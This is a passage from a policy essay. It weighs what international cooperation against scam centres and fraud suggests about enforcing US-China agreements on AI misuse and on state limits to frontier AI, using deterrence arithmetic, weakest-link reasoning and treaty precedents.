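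| Points of control | Banks, exchanges, telephone companies | AI companies, but not after weights are public | Chip makers and data centres |
| Speed | Money can move in minutes | Copies of a model can spread in hours | Large training runs take months |
| Tolerable failure | High | Very low for a weapon that could kill millions | Low if one violation brings a lasting military lead |

Limits on states should be easier to enforce than an agreement on misuse because there are fewer actors to monitor. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, points out that labs in the two countries build most of the top models and that the two countries also have the most powerful computing clusters. Inspectors would therefore have fairly few places to watch. But Chan also notes that anyone with several hundred dollars can use a frontier model, so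 those enforcing an agreement on misuse would face at least as many potential offenders as fraud police do.

Cooperation against fraud is politically easier because the offender is a private criminal. Cambodia could send Chen to China without admitting that its government had done anything wrong. A state that broke a limit on its own AI would have to reveal its own violation, and it would be very unlikely to arrest scientists for following its orders.

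Governments also agree more readily on harms than on tools. All of them can oppose a terrorist attack with an engineered virus, but an AI system that could help design the virus might also help design a vaccine. Agreement on military uses is even harder. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview published before President Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, Chan thought neither side was likely to accept binding limits that could constrain its own capabilities.

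There is more disagreement about physical traces. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the same collection as Chan, argues that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive footprints that help arms inspectors. This is a serious problem when a small group uses an existing model on rented machines, but less so when someone trains a new frontier model, which for now needs large data centres.

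Zheng Lefeng, another contributor, compares AI with nuclear technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricts states, but Zheng credits the system around it with also keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists. That system controlled scarce materials, made each government responsible for companies on its territory, and rested on a firm consensus that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He doubts that governments could copy this for AI, because models, computing power and data are spread widely across the civilian economy. His objection is strongest for models that people can already download. Advanced chips are still scarce enough for governments to control, but it is uncertain how long that will last.

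Speed also affects the two kinds of AI agreement differently. Fraud police may have five minutes to stop a payment and then wait a year for the evidence. Inspectors could have months to notice a large training run. Once the run ends, however, someone can copy the model in hours, and controlling it is then harder than stopping a payment because nobody can freeze the copies.

Fraud is therefore an easier case than AI for political agreement, but often a harder one for detection. States have failed to act against fraud even though they share the aim of stopping it, which is a reason to worry that they would also fail to act on AI agreements. But their failure to find small, mobile fraud groups is only weak evidence about whether inspectors could find a data centre.

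### Total effort and the weakest participant

How much harm one state's failure does depends on the kind of problem, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). For some shared goods, only the total effort matters. Cutting a tonne of greenhouse gas emissions, for example, helps equally in any country. For others, the result depends on the weakest participant. A disease is eradicated only when every country has stopped it from circulating.

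Reducing fraud depends mostly on countries' total effort, since closing a scam centre in Manila protects some people even if Myanmar does nothing. But if the group behind it soon resumes three-quarters of its business elsewhere, only a quarter of the apparent gain remains. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) studies an intermediate class of "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution has the most influence but larger ones still help. Fraud control may belong to this class, because operators look for the most permissive host country.

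Keeping a dangerous open-weight model out of circulation depends on the weakest participant, because if one developer in one country publishes it, people everywhere can get it. Barrett says the same of defence against bioterrorism, since a pathogen released anywhere threatens every country. He expects governments to spend too little on preventing such an attack, because each gets only part of the benefit and can't count on the others. He expects them to spend more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. Governments could likewise put more money into repairing vulnerable software than into restraining AI developers they don't control.

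The eradication of smallpox shows that an effort of this kind can succeed. Barrett cites an estimate that it brought about $45 billion in total benefits for about $98 million in international assistance. The poor countries where the disease persisted paid two-thirds of the cost, so the total was perhaps $300 million. Even though the benefits far exceeded the cost, the campaign nearly failed, because it had barely enough money and needed some lucky political events to succeed.

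The incentives for AI are worse than they were for smallpox. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, because it could then stop vaccinating, but a country might gain more than ever by keeping a powerful AI capability once all the others had given it up.

Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book on the same subject, notes that weakest-link problems give each country a reason to help stabilise the others. Madagascar's need for outside investigators fits this well. Anomaly also points out that the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, was relatively cheap to follow because industry had good substitutes for the banned chemicals. The most capable AI has no obvious substitute, so limiting it would cost the parties to an agreement more.

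A limit between two states has an advantage over a campaign in dozens of host states. Barrett argues that threats to suspend cooperation become less credible as the number of participants grows, because suspending it hurts everyone who has kept the agreement. If only the United States and China have agreed to hold back and one breaks the agreement, the other has an obvious reason to stop holding back too.

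### How likely punishment has to be

Suppose a violator gains G if it escapes and loses L if it is caught, which happens with probability p. Cheating doesn't pay on average when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

pL > (1 − p)G, or L/G > (1 − p)/p

If the probability of being caught, p, is 0.02, the loss must be more than 49 times the gain. A fraud organiser who stands to make $1 million would have to face a penalty that he valued at more than $49 million. If p is 0.8, the loss need only exceed a quarter of the gain. Deterring a violator at the lower probability therefore takes a threat almost 200 times as severe as at the higher one.

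If fraud resembles the first example and secret AI training the second, AI limits could be much easier to enforce. Neither probability has been measured. Scam-centre owners are rarely tried, which suggests that p is low for them, though it may be considerably higher for callers. For AI, a rate of 0.8 might be realistic for a huge training run at a declared data centre, but would be far too optimistic for a smaller one at a hidden site.

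The calculation also assumes that detection leads to punishment, which the history of scam centres gives good reason to doubt. Almost everyone concerned knew where KK Park was, but it operated for years because the people who could close it didn't, or lost little by leaving it open. An AI agreement could have the same weakness, and better sensors would do little to fix it. If inspectors found 80 per cent of violations but other states penalised only a quarter of those, p would be 0.2, and the loss would have to exceed four times the gain.

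The size of the gain matters as well, and a forbidden system that could decide a war might seem worth almost any penalty. A government may also overestimate its chances of escaping detection, and a formula for rational deterrence offers little protection against that mistake.

### When one escape is too many

Now suppose 20 actors each try to evade a control, and each is caught independently with probability 0.95. The chance that all of them are caught is

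0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

On average, the police would catch 19 of the 20 groups. If the groups were fraud rings of equal size that nobody replaced, losses would fall by about 95 per cent, which would be an extraordinary success. If they were trying to build a weapon that could kill millions, there would be a 64 per cent chance that the police would miss at least one.

Governments can tolerate a few failures in fighting fraud because each does limited harm, some of it reversible. A bank can refund a customer, and a government can raid the next centre. Neither remedy helps people who have died in an engineered epidemic. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching all 20 groups, the authorities would need to catch each with a probability of about 99.7 per cent, which is far higher than anything in the fraud record.

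Enforcement is much more likely to catch every actor when there are fewer of them. With two instead of 20, the same 95 per cent rate would catch both about 90 per cent of the time. This supports controlling capabilities while only a handful of developers have them more than it supports a treaty that tries to restrain everyone after a model has spread.

The example is too pessimistic if most groups that evade one control fail for other reasons. If only one in ten of those that evade it could complete an attack, each of the 20 groups would have a 0.5 per cent chance of success, and the chance of at least one attack would be about 10 per cent. O'Hanlon suggests an extra barrier of this kind, screening people who want to use advanced tools for making DNA. Payment checks work similarly against fraud, because they can stop a victim's money from leaving even when nobody has recognised the deepfake.

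The assumption of independence may also be wrong. If all the inspectors relied on the same faulty chip log, several violators could escape together. In the extreme case, where either all 20 are caught or none are, the chance of catching all of them would rise to 95 per cent. But there would also be a 5 per cent chance that all 20 escape, which would be much worse than a single escape.

### Predictions about misuse by criminals and terrorists

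The United States and China will probably share warnings and some case information about AI misuse before they accept any restriction on themselves. Police in FRONTIER+ already work together against fraud, and American and Chinese police both took part in the Dubai raids. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls misuse by non-state actors, including AI-enabled fraud, the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Hass and Chan's interview lists non-binding safety guidelines, limited information sharing and an emergency hotline as modest first steps.

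The dialogue and incident channel announced in September fit this prediction because the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) set no limits on either side. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, the United States also suggested asking American and Chinese labs to police themselves and share information.

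There is strong evidence that governments will set up such arrangements, but only moderate evidence that they will use them. The Madagascar case is a reason to doubt that they will, because the two countries' police worked against the same compounds and American investigators still couldn't interview some of the suspects. The prediction would be wrong if a serious AI-enabled attack harmed both countries and neither passed the other any useful information. It would also be wrong if they agreed to binding limits first.

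A second prediction is that misuse will move to whichever capable model has the fewest restrictions. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and wants common guidelines to prevent it. The evidence from fraud is strong, since KK Park's operators and Huione's vendors moved elsewhere and copies of Microsoft's voice model stayed online. American and Chinese guidelines could delay this movement, since the two countries produce most of the best models, but they wouldn't affect copies people already had. The prediction would be wrong if joint restrictions reduced total misuse and the use of older or less restricted models didn't rise.

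States that lack the means to police AI misuse will probably accept foreign help sooner than states whose officials profit from that misuse. The cases of Madagascar and Myanmar support this prediction, but two countries are not much evidence, and Madagascar may still refuse the American extradition requests. A better test would follow many states after they were offered investigators and equipment. If the states with the most corrupt police accepted as readily as the rest, and prosecuted the local people who protect offenders, the lesson from scam centres would not apply to AI misuse.

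### Predictions about limits on states

The fraud record is little help in predicting whether the United States and China will sign an agreement to limit their own AI. Military rivalry and commercial gain will influence that decision more than anything that happened in Cambodia. Chan's doubt about binding limits is based on these interests, and would be just as reasonable if police had closed every scam centre.

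The record is more useful for predicting what states would do after signing an agreement. They would probably carry out the easy and visible parts promptly, and some would claim more compliance than outsiders could confirm. Myanmar made such a claim when it announced the demolition of KK Park, as did Cambodia when it declared that no compounds remained. The theory of Downs and colleagues also predicts this pattern, since governments readily do what requires little of them.

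This prediction has moderate support. Myanmar and Cambodia are weaker states than the leading AI powers, and neither had accepted regular inspections. A treaty that let inspectors into data centres at short notice would make false claims much riskier. If several years of such inspections found that chip declarations were consistently accurate, the comparison with scam centres would have been misleading.

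Large AI training runs should be easier to detect than fraud rings, which investigators have a poor record of finding. This expectation is based on the chip supply and the size of data centres, not on the fraud cases, and it holds only while dangerous capabilities need that much hardware. If a developer trained a prohibited system on a few ordinary-looking machines, or reached the same capability by modifying an open-weight model, detecting it would be much more like finding a scam centre in a rented flat.

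An alleged violation of an AI agreement would also be harder to settle than a dispute over a scam compound. Photographs eventually made it possible to check Myanmar's claims, but two governments could inspect the same model and still disagree about whether its abilities crossed a threshold. The fraud record gives no precedent for resolving that kind of disagreement, and countries opt out of treaty courts too often for their opt-outs to be informative.

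### Whether joint police work builds trust

Cooperation on fraud could help governments cooperate on AI even if the fraud record predicts little. Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection as Chan, argues for small, well-defined projects that build trust "through practice rather than declaration". He expects repeated contact to produce working-level trust and procedures that governments couldn't create by starting with an ambitious agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander take a similar view of technical exchanges on AI, which is why they would leave red lines until later. But none of them argues that joint raids on scam centres would lead to limits on advanced AI.

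The general idea has some historical support. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes American efforts to share permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Earlier contact between specialists helped the United States share the technology with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. But those specialists had been discussing nuclear weapons all along. For cooperation on fraud cases to lead to agreements on AI limits, trust would have to pass between officials who do different work and may never meet.

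Few people worked on both police cooperation and the AI talks in 2026. FBI Director Kash Patel dealt with China's minister of public security, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in the AI talks. The Dubai raids came a month before the Trump-Xi summit, where the two governments agreed on the AI dialogue, but a general improvement in relations could explain both. In September the two governments announced their AI incident channel while China was taking suspects out of Madagascar. Progress on AI evidently didn't depend on smooth police cooperation.

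Some specialists think trust is the wrong goal. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that they required "mutual self-interest" and not mutual trust. In Hass and Chan's interview, Chan says that work against shared threats doesn't require broad trust. This view fits the Dubai operation, which both police forces could support without settling any larger dispute. It also implies that fraud cooperation has narrower benefits, because governments that cooperate on fraud out of self-interest may have opposite interests on military AI.

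Xiao partly reverses the order of the trust-building argument. She thinks the main obstacles to AI cooperation are political, and that technical talks need a minimum of confidence to make progress. She advises against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They discussed AI anyway, though the restrictions may have made a more substantial agreement harder to reach.

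Cooperation carries risks. RAND notes that a test of whether a model can help hackers could also help someone train it to do so. American officials had a related worry about giving Pakistan nuclear locks, since better control might have encouraged it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Exchanging the account numbers of fraud suspects is a safer place to start because it carries much less of this risk, but for the same reason governments learn little from it about sharing sensitive information on AI.

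The trust argument also requires police cooperation to survive political disputes, and cooperation between the United States and China has not reliably done so. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended cooperation on criminal legal assistance, transnational crime and illegal drugs. The two countries resumed work on drugs after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. China stopped the cooperation because the United States valued it, so the usefulness of such contacts can itself be a reason to withhold them.

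Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier talks on AI had similar trouble, turning into airings of grievances or getting derailed by unrelated issues. But British and Chinese police worked together for years on the Qian Zhimin case despite disputes over Hong Kong and alleged spying. Police contacts can therefore outlast political quarrels, though a government can also end them in a day.

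The trust argument would be stronger if the AI incident channel used procedures or contacts that police had developed, or if officials kept the channel open during a crisis that stopped other talks. So far there is no good evidence that cooperation against fraud has changed how either government treats AI.

### Biological weapons and ransomware

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when states ban a weapon without a way to check on one another. The treaty took effect in 1975 and bans the development and possession of biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined but secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on inspections, and more than two decades later the parties still had not agreed on how to verify compliance.

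This is a closer precedent for limits on state AI than fraud is, because the violator was a government that wanted the weapon. It also shows that shared condemnation can fail even where scam centres play no part. But laboratories are small and have many lawful uses, whereas frontier AI still depends on large data centres. AI negotiators therefore have a better chance of agreeing on useful inspections, provided they do so before that dependence ends.

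Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, is closer to AI misuse. Many of the gangs have operated from Russia, which has capable police but doesn't extradite its citizens. In May 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline interrupted fuel supplies to the eastern United States. President Biden raised ransomware with President Putin the next month, and in January 2022 Russia announced that it had arrested 14 alleged members of REvil, a different gang from the one behind the pipeline attack, at the request of the United States.

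The case suggests that a government can act quickly against criminals it has tolerated when the harm is serious enough to involve presidents. A dangerous AI attack might get that attention, though most fraud never does. But Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and by April a Russian official said the United States had closed their cybersecurity channel. The arrests had shown that the two governments could work together, but that wasn't enough to keep the channel open.
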